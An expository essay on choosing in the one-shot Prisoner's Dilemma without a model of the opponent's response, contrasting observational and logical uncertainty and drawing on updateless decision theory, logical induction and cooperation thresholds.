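# Logical and observational uncertainty in decision theory: acting without a model of how an opponent will respond

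## The problem: choosing when the other side's response is unknown

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Game theory covers cases where the result also depends on other agents' choices. A hard problem arises where the two subjects overlap, when an agent must act without a model of how another agent's choice varies with its own. The two agents may never have met, or the first may have a complete description of the second and still be unable to work out what it will do. Can an agent in this position choose sensibly at all, or should it choose whatever option leaves it least open to exploitation?

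Much of the argument about this problem uses a single game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* traces it to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible bearing on nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. A prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted, but the prosecutor arranges early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences on a firearms charge.

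### The case for defecting

Each player either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (confesses). The payoffs are T for a lone defector, R for each player when both cooperate, P for each when both defect, and S for a lone cooperator. Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma, and a common choice is 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the table, the agent's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
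|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hofstadter's (1985) version of the prisoner's dilemma suits this problem better than the original story about prisoners. You receive a letter from a "Platonia Institute" saying that it has picked you and one other anonymous "leading rational thinker" for a cash giveaway. Each of you must send a one-word telegram within 48 hours, either "cooperate" or "defect". If you both cooperate, you get $3 each. If you both defect, you get $1 each. A lone cooperator gets nothing. The game is played only once, so neither player can reward or punish the other in a later round, and you know almost nothing about the other player.

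If the opponent cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the agent a higher payoff in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the agent seems to need no opinion about what the opponent will do. The opponent can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument for defecting requires only that each player know their own payoffs.

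Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* lists two other reasons to defect, though he ranks dominance as the most powerful of the three. First, defecting is the maximin choice, the one with the best guaranteed result, because a defector gets at least 1 while a cooperator may get 0. Second, mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If both players cooperate, either can go from 3 to 5 by switching. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by switching. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

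People have questioned how much weight to give an equilibrium since the game was devised. Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in the game because they thought it was a counterexample to the claim that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

### What the argument takes for granted

An agent that is unsure of the result can rank its options by expected utility: it multiplies the value of each possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products. Let the agent cooperate with probability *p* and the opponent with probability *q*, each using a private randomising device. The agent's expected payoff is then

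5(1 − *p*)*q* + 3*pq* + 1(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + 0·*p*(1 − *q*),

which simplifies to 1 + 4*q* − *p*(1 + *q*). The agent's own choice enters only through the last term, and that term is a loss. Whatever *q* may be, the agent does best by setting *p* to zero. This is the dominance argument again, in the language of probabilities.

But the formula has only one *q* in it. The opponent cooperates with the same probability whichever move the agent makes. For two unconnected randomising devices that is correct. For two people who reason alike, or two copies of a computer program, it may well be wrong. So it helps to write two numbers where the formula had one. Let q_C be the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and q_D the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the agent defects. The pair is the opponent's conditional response, and the difference q_C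 − q_D is the dependence between the two choices. The expected payoffs become

- cooperate: 3q_C
- defect: 5q_D + 1(1 − q_D) = 1 + 4q_D

If q_C and q_D both equal *q*, the expected payoff from defecting is higher by 1 + *q*, which is at least 1. If the opponent is certain to make the same move as the agent, q_C is 1 and q_D is 0, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 3 and defecting has one of 1. Between these extremes, cooperation has the higher expected payoff once the dependence between the two moves is strong enough, and the payoffs determine how strong it must be.

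In the table, 5 is still more than 3, and 1 is still more than 0. But each comparison within a column holds the opponent's move fixed while the agent changes its own. If the opponent's move tends to match the agent's, and the tie is strong, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting should expect its payoff to fall from 3 to 1 more often than not, rather than rise from 3 to 5.

A reader commenting on *Other prespective on resolving the Prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong (an online forum where much of this discussion has taken place), makes the same point with an oracle that either answers correctly or stays silent. Asking the oracle what the opponent will do is useless, since the agent should defect on either answer. The agent should instead ask whether the opponent will make the same move as it does. If the answer is yes, cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 1, so the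 agent should cooperate. If the answer is no, cooperating brings 0 and defecting brings 5, so it should defect.

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, another post from the same forum, treats the extreme case as the normal one for ideal players. It traces the argument for defection to the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would prefer an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, should prefer it without knowing which. The post objects that two rational players who know everything about the game and each other must decide alike, so the only possible results are 3, 3 and 1, 1, and both players prefer 3, 3. The premise is strong. Hofstadter's letter partly meets it by vouching for the other player's rationality, but few opponents are guaranteed to decide as the agent does.

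A defender of dominance can also reply that the accomplice sits in another cell, which nothing the agent does now can reach, so q_C and q_D should be equal however similar the two prisoners are. Whether that is right depends on what "given that the agent cooperates" means, and decision theories interpret it differently. Either way, the dominance argument works only if q_C equals q_D, and an agent that knows nothing about how its opponent responds has not been told that they are equal.

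### Two ways of not knowing

An agent can lack values for q_C and q_D because of observational uncertainty, which means not knowing a fact because one has not seen the evidence for it. Suppose that two computer programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma and neither can read the other's code. Neither knows which program it is playing against, but it would if it could read the code.

Now suppose the agent has the program's full code. It may still be unable to predict the output, because the computation would take too long to finish before the agent must move. This is logical uncertainty: not knowing what follows from facts one already has. What the agent knows already determines the output, so it needs no further observation, only the time or skill to derive the answer.

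### Dai's mathematical intuition

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed a design for an agent that would act under logical uncertainty. His post *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the agent as a program, S, with access to its own source code. S receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y, its decision. The question of how the agent should decide is a question about what S should be, so "run S" doesn't answer it.

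Dai first considers what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than another string Z. Any program that calls S as a subroutine will receive Y, and one can trace the effects from there. The choice can also affect programs that never call S. A program might call S′, a subroutine with different code that always gives the same output as S. If S returns Y on input X, S′ does too, and the program calling S′ receives Y. Dai calls effects of this wider kind logical consequences. They can occur even if S′ agrees with S on only some inputs, or returns only the first bit of S's output.

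The physical world comes in as one more program with S running somewhere inside it. Since the agent may not know which program describes its world, Dai gives it a list of programs that it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, together with a utility function U over the ways in which they might run, E1, E2, E3 and so on. An agent that could see every consequence of each output would only have to pick the best one. But no real agent is "logically omniscient", as Dai puts it. How to handle uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem, so he put in a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies the missing beliefs. For each possible output Y, this module produces a probability distribution P_Y over the ways in which the programs might run. The agent then returns the Y that maximises

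Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩).

Dai calls the use of expected utility here a temporary placeholder too. The proposal later became known as Updateless Decision Theory.

The important feature here is that each output has its own distribution. Dai's first example shows the effect. An agent starts with $100 and someone tosses a coin. On heads, the agent may give up the $100. On tails, Omega, the stock name in this literature for an extremely good predictor, pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have given up the money on heads. An agent that hears "heads" and considers only that branch will keep its $100. Dai's agent weighs both branches, because its choice on heads also bears on what Omega predicts on tails. Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicts "give" if the agent gives, and *b* the probability that it predicts "give" if the agent refuses. With utility equal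 to money, giving is worth ½(0) + ½(100 + 10,000*a*) and refusing is worth ½(100) + ½(100 + 10,000*b*). Giving is better whenever *a* − *b* exceeds 0.01. Dai asks only for "a sufficiently large margin"; the 0.01 follows from his figures.

The numbers *a* and *b* serve the same purpose as q_C and q_D. In Dai's form, the world of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that runs S and the opponent's program and assigns payoffs according to the table. For the output "cooperate", the module assigns probabilities to the possible runs, and the probabilities of those in which the opponent cooperates add up to q_C. Doing the same for "defect" gives q_D. The agent then only has to compare 3q_C with 1 + 4q_D.

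The remaining difficulty is how to build the module, which Dai did not claim to know. A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates the difficulty with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega asks two skilled people to design an AI each. The AIs will face some single-player problems and then a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, with their code hidden, and each designer will receive their own AI's total score. The question is whether the AIs will cooperate. The commenter did not think it irrational for people to defect in a one-shot game. But then the designers should make their AIs defect too, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise general decision procedure. The commenter thought such exceptions were bad and tried another rule, that an AI should do what its creator would want it to do, but was "still quite confused".

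### The exchange of June 2010

In June 2010, two participants in a LessWrong discussion argued over what an agent with such a module should do in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it is very unsure of its opponent. One objected to cooperating, saying that an agent that cooperates under complete uncertainty can be exploited.

The other participant asked what "complete uncertainty" meant, and replied that how exploitable an agent is depends on who is trying to exploit it, and that the opponent is uncertain too. Against Omega, the agent should probably be certain, because Omega will find the exact circumstances in which the agent loses, but a fallible opponent may not find them. The agent can then count on something better than the worst case, so not knowing how bad the worst case would be is not fatal. The participant compared this to worst-case and average-case analysis of algorithms, and recommended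 aiming somewhere between the two.

The critic then argued that being part of some Nash equilibrium is one of the minimum requirements for a good strategy, and that a strategy that cooperates whenever its mathematical intuition module gives no answer cannot meet it. A program that always defects does meet it. So does a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, provided that the players are choosing programs and the programs can read each other's code. LaVictoire (2014) calls such a program CliqueBot and credits Moshe Tennenholtz with observing in 2004 that it forms an equilibrium of this program-choosing game. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who submits any other program meets defection and gets at most 1.

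The defender rejected both the critic's standard, Nash equilibrium, and the critic's description of a module that can return nothing. In the defender's view, Nash equilibrium is far from a generally convincing argument, and the module always gives probabilities for the different outcomes, based on the agent's observational and logical uncertainty at the time. Once the agent has probabilities for the opponent's move conditional on each of its own moves, the choice is straightforward, at least if one assumes expected utility, and equilibrium is no longer relevant. An agent needs makeshift rules from game theory only when it has no such module and no such probabilities.

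## Separating what has not been observed from what has not been worked out

To give an agent values for q_C and q_D, a mathematical intuition module has to handle both observational uncertainty (missing evidence) and logical uncertainty (unfinished reasoning). Bayesian probability theory gives a standard treatment of observational uncertainty, but researchers still disagree about what a correct treatment of logical uncertainty would look like.

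An agent represents observational uncertainty by listing the ways the world might be, giving each a probability, and revising the probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to its opponent running program A and 0.4 to its running program B. Half the copies of A and a quarter of the copies of B arrive with a signed message from the program's author. If the agent sees a signed message, the weight on A is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the weight on B is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so the probability of A rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The agent can use Bayes' theorem in this way because both programs are consistent with everything it knew beforehand.

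### Logical omniscience

The method fails when the agent knows the program but not its output, because only one output is consistent with the code. Let φ be the sentence "program A cooperates", and suppose that A cooperates. Then φ is a theorem, since writing out A's run step by step proves it. Every statement implies a theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. Under the axioms of probability, if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X. Since "1 + 1 = 2" has probability 1, φ must also have probability 1. If A defects, the same argument gives "program A defects" probability 1, so φ has probability 0.

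The axioms therefore rule out a probability of 0.7 that a known program cooperates, however long the program takes to run. They require the agent to assign the right value, 0 or 1. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. The axioms don't help the agent find out which value is right, so it would have to run the program or find a shortcut. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

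The usual argument for the axioms has the same problem. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together lose money whatever happens. People whose probabilities break the axioms are open to Dutch books, and many take this as proof that such probabilities are irrational. But suppose the agent gives φ a probability of 0.7 and will sell for 70 cents a ticket that pays $1 if A cooperates. A bookmaker who has run A and seen it cooperate can buy the ticket and be certain of making 30 cents, despite having observed nothing about the world that the agent hasn't. As Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing one logical fact that the agent doesn't, so only a logically omniscient agent would be safe.

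Omniscience would also make the conditional response hard to define. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. The agent will take exactly one action, so a sufficiently accurate description gives every other action probability zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. An agent with that description would have a value for q_C or for q_D, but not both. To compare its options in this way, an agent has to be unsure of its own output while it deliberates. (What "if I cooperate" should mean for such an agent is a further dispute.)

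### Weakening the axioms

The philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* opens with a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking tied the axioms to what the person knows, so that they must assign probability 1 to a logical truth only if they know it to be true. The Dutch book argument then supports a weaker rule, because losing a bet for reasons the person could not have seen does not show that they reasoned badly.

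Suspending the rule about implication until someone has proved the implication permits the agent to give φ a probability of 0.7, but it also permits 0.1 or 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues object to every proposal of this kind because the agent needs a probability before there is a proof, and a suspended rule doesn't supply one.

In 1964 Haim Gaifman set out the conditions for probabilities on logical sentences to be coherent. Provable sentences must get 1, refutable sentences must get 0, and if two sentences provably exclude each other, the probability that one or the other holds must be the sum of their separate probabilities. These conditions describe a reasoner with unlimited time to think. In 2004 he turned to reasoners with limited resources. On this later approach, an agent's probabilities cover a limited stock of sentences and need respect only the logical relations that the agent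 can establish within that stock. Suppose the stock contains "A cooperates", "A defects" and the fact that exactly one of these is true, but not the millions of steps in A's run. The two probabilities must then add up to 1, but neither has to be 0 or 1. This approach provides more structure than Hacking's rule, but it still doesn't favour a probability of 0.7 for "A cooperates" over one of 0.1.

### Prices on sentences

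Garrabrant and colleagues tried to narrow the choice by asking what a reasoner's beliefs would be like over a long period. They treat the reasoner as the operator of a stock market. Each logical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and will buy or sell shares at that price. The price serves as the sentence's probability, so a price of 70 cents on φ means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.7.

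A deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of proved sentences, much as a community of mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner's task is to set accurate prices well before the proofs appear.

The other participants are traders. A trader is a procedure that takes the day's number and the history of prices, including today's, and returns orders to buy and sell. An efficiently computable trader has to produce its strategy for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could exploit a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. By buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above, it would profit at any price. A continuous trader moves gradually from buying to selling, so at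 some price it does neither. An opponent in a game could create the same problem by computing the probability the agent assigns to the opponent cooperating, and then doing whatever the agent thinks less likely.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader might lose everything it has paid. Afterwards every share is worth $1, so the trader makes 50 cents a day without end, and the most it could ever have lost is what it paid before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation by valuing the trader's holdings each day in every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with what the deductive process has published so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

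A trader can profit without anyone running the program. Suppose shares of "A cooperates" cost 20 cents, shares of "A defects" cost 30 cents, and the deductive process has shown that A does one or the other. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth $10 whatever A does. A market that kept offering those prices would lose without limit, so the reasoner has to make the two prices add up to about $1 before it knows what A does.

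A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. The criterion is a weaker form of the ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker may profit from a logical fact that the reasoner lacks, but no efficient method can keep profiting forever while risking only a limited sum.

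Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. For any trader, one can find prices at which it makes no trades. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders from a list, combines their orders into those of a single "supertrader", and sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit.

### What the prices guarantee

Many properties follow from this criterion, usually by a proof that some trader could exploit prices that lacked the property. For example, prices converge. If the price of a sentence rose above 60 cents and fell below 40 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high price forever. In the limit, the prices also meet Gaifman's three conditions from 1964.

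The results about speed matter more to an agent that has to predict a program. Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, that no general proof of this exists, and that each run takes far longer than the last. Once *n* is large enough, a logical inductor will, by day *n*, give a probability close to 1 to the claim that run *n* outputs 0, 1 or 2, even if run *n* will take thousands of days to finish. This works for any sequence of provable sentences that a fast procedure can write down, however hard they are to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

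If a sequence has no pattern that an efficient procedure can find, a logical inductor learns the frequency. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, for example, it eventually assigns a probability of about 0.1 to the claim that a distant digit is a 7. This goes further than Hacking's account or Gaifman's, which is limited to a restricted stock of sentences. If program A's behaviour depends on such a digit, one probability is better than the others, even though the digit is already fixed and the probability axioms would require 0 or 1.

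But all these results describe what happens eventually. In a single game, the agent needs the price of one sentence on one day, and the criterion doesn't constrain that price, so today's price for "A cooperates" could be 99 cents even if A defects. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, because a trader can make only a limited profit from mistakes over a finite period.

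There is also no general rule for how long to wait. Suppose a computable rule took a sentence and a margin and returned a deadline, after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. Running two searches side by side would then settle whether any sentence was provable. The first would look for a proof, and the second would look for a day when the price was outside some margin after that margin's deadline. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that has no proof, and the second search succeeds. But no procedure can decide provability in every case for a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, so no such rule can exist.

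There is reason to expect a logical inductor to assign a decent probability to "A cooperates" if it has run for a long time on similar questions, because it will have assigned probabilities to many sentences about other programs and seen how those turned out. This leaves open how long is long enough and whether A is similar in the ways that matter. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they note that it does not decide what to think about. An agent with a minute left before its move therefore can't use logical induction to work out how to spend that minute on A.

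### An opponent with two possible programs

Suppose the agent has the code of programs A and B and knows that the opponent runs A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. B always defects. A computes a very distant digit of π, defects if it is 0, 1 or 2, and otherwise copies the agent's move. The opponent sees the agent's move before making its own, which avoids any argument about what "if the agent cooperates" means.

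The agent can't compute the digit in time, so it gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that A copies. If it cooperates, the opponent cooperates only if it runs A and A copies:

q_C = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42.

If the agent defects, both programs defect, so q_D is 0. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.42 = 1.26, slightly more than the expected payoff of 1 from defecting, so the agent should cooperate.

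The 0.6 is observational and the 0.7 is logical, but this difference doesn't affect their product. An agent with a 0.7 chance of facing A and a 0.6 probability that A copies would also get 0.42 and should make the same choice. An agent that has to move now can therefore calculate expected utility without separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

The difference appears once the agent can reduce its uncertainty. Here is what it can expect to get if it settles one or both questions before moving.

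| What the agent learns before it moves | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.26 |
| The digit | 1.56 |
| Which program the opponent runs | 1.66 |
| Both | 1.84 |

If the agent learns that the digit is from 3 to 9, q_C rises to 0.6 and cooperating is worth 1.8. If the digit is 0, 1 or 2, the agent defects and gets 1. The expected payoff is 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.56, so computing the digit is worth 0.30 to the agent, and it should do so if the computation itself reduces its payoff by less than that. Learning which program it faces is worth 0.40, but the agent can learn this only by observing the opponent or finding other evidence, not by reasoning alone.

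### An opponent that has already done the work

Multiplying 0.6 by 0.7 is correct only if the choice of program is independent of the digit. This may fail if the opponent's designer also picks which digit A will compute. If the designer picks at random, 0.7 is still correct. But a designer with a fast computer and a few weeks can search for a position in π that holds a 0, 1 or 2 and write that position into the code. The program still appears to the agent to have a 0.7 chance of copying, so the agent cooperates and gets nothing.

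Let *s* be the share of A's designers who have made such a search. Then q_C is 0.42 × (1 − *s*), and cooperating is worth 1.26 × (1 − *s*). That falls below 1, the payoff from defecting, once *s* is above about 0.21. So the agent can keep cooperating if it thinks a tenth of designers have made the search, but not if it thinks a quarter have. The June 2010 objection, that an agent which cooperates while uncertain can be exploited, is therefore correct only for some values of *s*.

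An opponent might also have peeked at a hidden coin, but to prevent this the agent can ask for the coin to be tossed after both sides have submitted their programs, or have someone guard it. The agent can't prevent an opponent from calculating the digit, because anyone with the code and enough computing time can do so without leaving any sign.

The agent can protect itself by making the opponent commit to the logical question before the opponent can work out the answer. Martín Soto suggests something similar for bets on a digit of π. The person offering the bet asks the other party for a random number before revealing the game, then uses that number to pick the digit. In the example, the agent could insist on choosing the position that A will compute. The designer's search would then not affect the 0.7, however powerful the designer's computer is.

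The opponent may also have worked out something about the agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate, while the agent does not yet know its own decision. This can help the agent, since the programmers may cooperate if they predict that it will. In the π example, the opponent's advance work was harmful because the opponent used it to choose a misleading program. When the opponent works on predicting the agent, the effect depends on what it does with the prediction.

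### Whether to act on a logical discovery

Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a LessWrong post of February 2024, that learning a logical fact can hurt an agent, although it could only help in the cases so far. Soto starts from Wei Dai's bet, in which a predictor rewards an agent on one result of a coin toss if it would have given up $100 on the other. With a reward of $1,000, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450 before the toss. An updateless agent pays even after it has lost, because it follows the policy that looked best from its prior, the probabilities it held before the toss.

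The same problem arises if the coin is replaced by the question of whether the trillionth digit of π is even. An agent that hasn't computed the digit still assigns the policy of paying an expected value of $450. An agent that has computed it, and lets its choice depend on the answer, refuses to pay if the answer went against it. A predictor that reasons about what the agent would have done in the other case won't pay such an agent. The agent therefore has a reason not to act on the digit, but it also has ordinary reasons to use it, since mathematics is useful for many other things. Soto calls this a fundamental trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of ignoring what one has learned. Soto and Abram Demski had tried to design agents that learn logical facts using logical inductors, but according to Soto, the design did not settle exactly which facts an agent should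 update on.

A similar problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if it predicts that the agent will cooperate, and the agent has the opponent's code. An agent that derives the opponent's move and then chooses the best reply will always defect. The opponent predicts this and defects too, so each gets 1. As with the oracle, the agent does better if it works out only whether the two moves will match. Since they will, it cooperates and gets 3.

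Soto is mainly worried about conflicts such as Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down and both suffer badly if neither does. A player who waits to see what the other does, and backs down if the other is aggressive, invites aggression, so each has a reason to commit to aggression first. Thinking about the other player can also reveal that it is likely to be aggressive, which might persuade a player to back down, so each has a reason to commit even before thinking. If both do, they end up in the conflict each wanted to avoid. Soto describes such a commitment as a bet that one's prior is right, and likens responding to what one learns to playing against the worst case, because a player who responds gives up some bargaining power to make sure of avoiding conflict.

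One reply to the post objected that an updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant, because it responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it could work out the opponent's move and cooperate anyway. Soto agreed, and restated the problem as how to choose which discoveries should affect the agent's actions. The agent has to make that choice from its prior, before it knows what it will discover. Agents with different priors will choose differently, and may then fail to coordinate.

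This seems right to me as far as it goes, but how serious the problem is depends on how good the prior is. A sensible prior arguably already allows for the chance that it is missing something important. A participant in the discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* accepted that this helps, but argued that a prior has to end somewhere, and that it ends long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever.

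Another reader proposed a compromise: act on everything one computes, but remain updateless about what one observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it wouldn't rush to commit itself in Chicken. It would still pay when the bet is on a real coin, and would lose out only when the bet is on a digit of π, which the reader thought would be rare. Soto objected that philosophers since W. V. Quine have doubted that facts of logic can be sharply separated from facts of observation, and that other agents may not agree to the same rule. The first objection has less force for an agent with a program in front of it, which can usually tell whether it is running code or waiting for a message. The second is harder to answer, because a player that acts on everything it computes will back down when it works out that its opponent has committed to aggression.

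The reader then asked for a realistic bargaining case in which ignoring a logical discovery helps, because commitment races seemed more like a case where it does harm. Soto was short of time and left the question for a later conversation.

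## When conditional probabilities favour cooperation

An agent can choose its move by comparing the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting, whether its probabilities for the opponent's response reflect missing evidence or unfinished reasoning. Let q_C be the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and q_D the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the agent defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected payoff is 3q_C for cooperating and 1 + 4q_D for defecting, so cooperation is favoured when 3q_C is greater than 1 + 4q_D. The same calculation gives a rule for every Prisoner's Dilemma.

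If the agent cooperates, it gets R with probability q_C and S otherwise, so its expected payoff is S + (R − S)q_C. If it defects, it gets T with probability q_D and P otherwise, which comes to P + (T − P)q_D. Cooperating is better when the first amount is larger than the second, that is, when

q_C(R − S) − q_D(T − P) > P − S.

The essay *A Case for Cooperation* reaches the same rule.

Suppose an agent thinks its opponent will cooperate with probability 0.7 if the agent cooperates and 0.2 if the agent defects. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting is worth 1.8, so the agent should cooperate. If the first probability is 0.6 instead, both moves are worth 1.8. If both probabilities are 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3.

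The dependence, q_C − q_D, doesn't settle the matter alone. At (0.6, 0.2) it is 0.4 and the moves tie. At (0.4, 0) it is also 0.4, but cooperating wins by 1.2 to 1. At (0.8, 0.4) it is 0.4 again, and defecting wins by 2.6 to 2.4. Rearranging the rule shows why:

(q_C − q_D)(R − S) > (1 − q_D)(P − S) + q_D(T − R).

The right-hand side is the gain that the dominance argument relies on. An agent that defects gains P − S if the opponent was going to defect anyway, and T − R if it was going to cooperate. The left-hand side is the increase in the opponent's probability of cooperating that comes with the agent's own cooperation, multiplied by what the opponent's cooperation is worth to a cooperator. With the usual payoffs the condition is 3(q_C − q_D) > 1 + q_D, so the difference q_C − q_D must be larger when the agent thinks the opponent is more likely to cooperate with a defector.

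Sometimes one of the two probabilities is enough to rule out cooperation. The agent should defect if q_C is 1/3 or less, since q_D can't be below 0, or if q_D is 1/2 or more, since q_C can't be above 1. For example, an agent that expects its opponent to cooperate half the time even when the agent defects should defect, and it needn't work out q_C.

### When cooperating has a fixed price

The rule is simpler if cooperating always costs the agent the same amount, *c*, and always gives the other player the same amount, *b*, with *b* larger than *c*. Then R is *b* − *c*, S is −*c*, T is *b* and P is 0. Both R − S and T − P equal *b*, and P − S equals *c*, so the agent should cooperate when

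q_C − q_D > *c*/*b*.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, a player gets 4 by keeping their cap and receiving the other, 3 if they swap, 1 if both keep their caps, and 0 by giving theirs away for nothing. Bill should give Rose his cap if doing so raises the probability of receiving hers by more than 1/3. Only the size of the increase matters, so a rise from 0 to 0.4 has the same effect as one from 0.6 to 1.

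The dependence needed to favour cooperation varies greatly with how much a player gives up by cooperating. In the prison sentences that *A Case for Cooperation* uses, a prisoner who stays silent adds one year to their own sentence and takes two years off the accomplice's, so the dependence must be above 1/2. Wei Dai's bet with the predictor isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, but its threshold of 0.01 is calculated the same way, by dividing the $100 given up by the $10,000 prize.

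With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting against an opponent that defects and 2 less against one that cooperates. The agent therefore has to know q_D as well as the dependence.

### An opponent that may make the same choice

An agent will rarely have q_C and q_D ready to hand. It may find it easier to ask how likely it is that its opponent will end up making the same choice, and how the opponent would behave otherwise. Let *w* be the probability that the opponent's move matches the agent's, whichever that is. With probability 1 − *w* the opponent instead chooses independently, and cooperates with probability *k*. Then

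q_C = *w* + (1 − *w*)*k* and q_D = (1 − *w*)*k*,

and the dependence is simply *w*.

An appendix to the post *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* works through this case. Alice is unsure whether she and Bob are "decision-entangled", meaning that they will make the same choice. She calculates her expected payoff by conditioning on her own move, which some decision theorists would say she shouldn't do.

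The threshold is easiest to find by treating the two possibilities separately. If the moves match, cooperating gets the agent 3 rather than 1, a gain of 2. If the opponent chooses independently, cooperating loses 2 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, an average loss of 1 + *k*. The agent should cooperate when 2*w* exceeds (1 − *w*)(1 + *k*), which gives

*w* > (1 + *k*) / (3 + *k*).

If an independent opponent always defects, *k* is 0 and the threshold is 1/3. The threshold rises to 3/7, or about 0.43, at *k* = 1/2 and to 1/2 at *k* = 1. An agent that gives matching a probability above 1/2 therefore maximises its expected payoff by cooperating, whatever *k* is. If the probability is below 1/3, it should defect. It has to estimate *k* only when the probability is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the *Appendix* leaves open how Alice should do that.

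For the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/3 whatever the value of *k*. Johannes Treutlein suggested the explanation in the *Appendix*, which is that these payoffs are "additively decomposable": each player's total is the sum of one amount that depends on their own move and another that depends on the other player's. This is the earlier case in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount. The *Appendix* includes an informal proof that the threshold doesn't depend on *k* in any symmetric game of this kind.

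In the usual game, the threshold rises with *k*, even though a higher *k* means a kinder opponent, because the agent gains more by exploiting a cooperator than by protecting itself from a defector. Defecting against a cooperator gains the agent 2, while defecting against a defector gains it only 1, since it gets 1 instead of 0. A kinder opponent does ease the worry Hofstadter gives his reader, of being "suckered" by a rotten defector, but it also makes the larger gain more likely.

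This depends on the payoffs. If they are 5, 4, 2 and 0, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting loses 2 against a defector but only 1 against a cooperator. The threshold then falls from 1/2 at *k* = 0 to 1/3 at *k* = 1, so an agent has more reason to cooperate if it expects strangers to cooperate.

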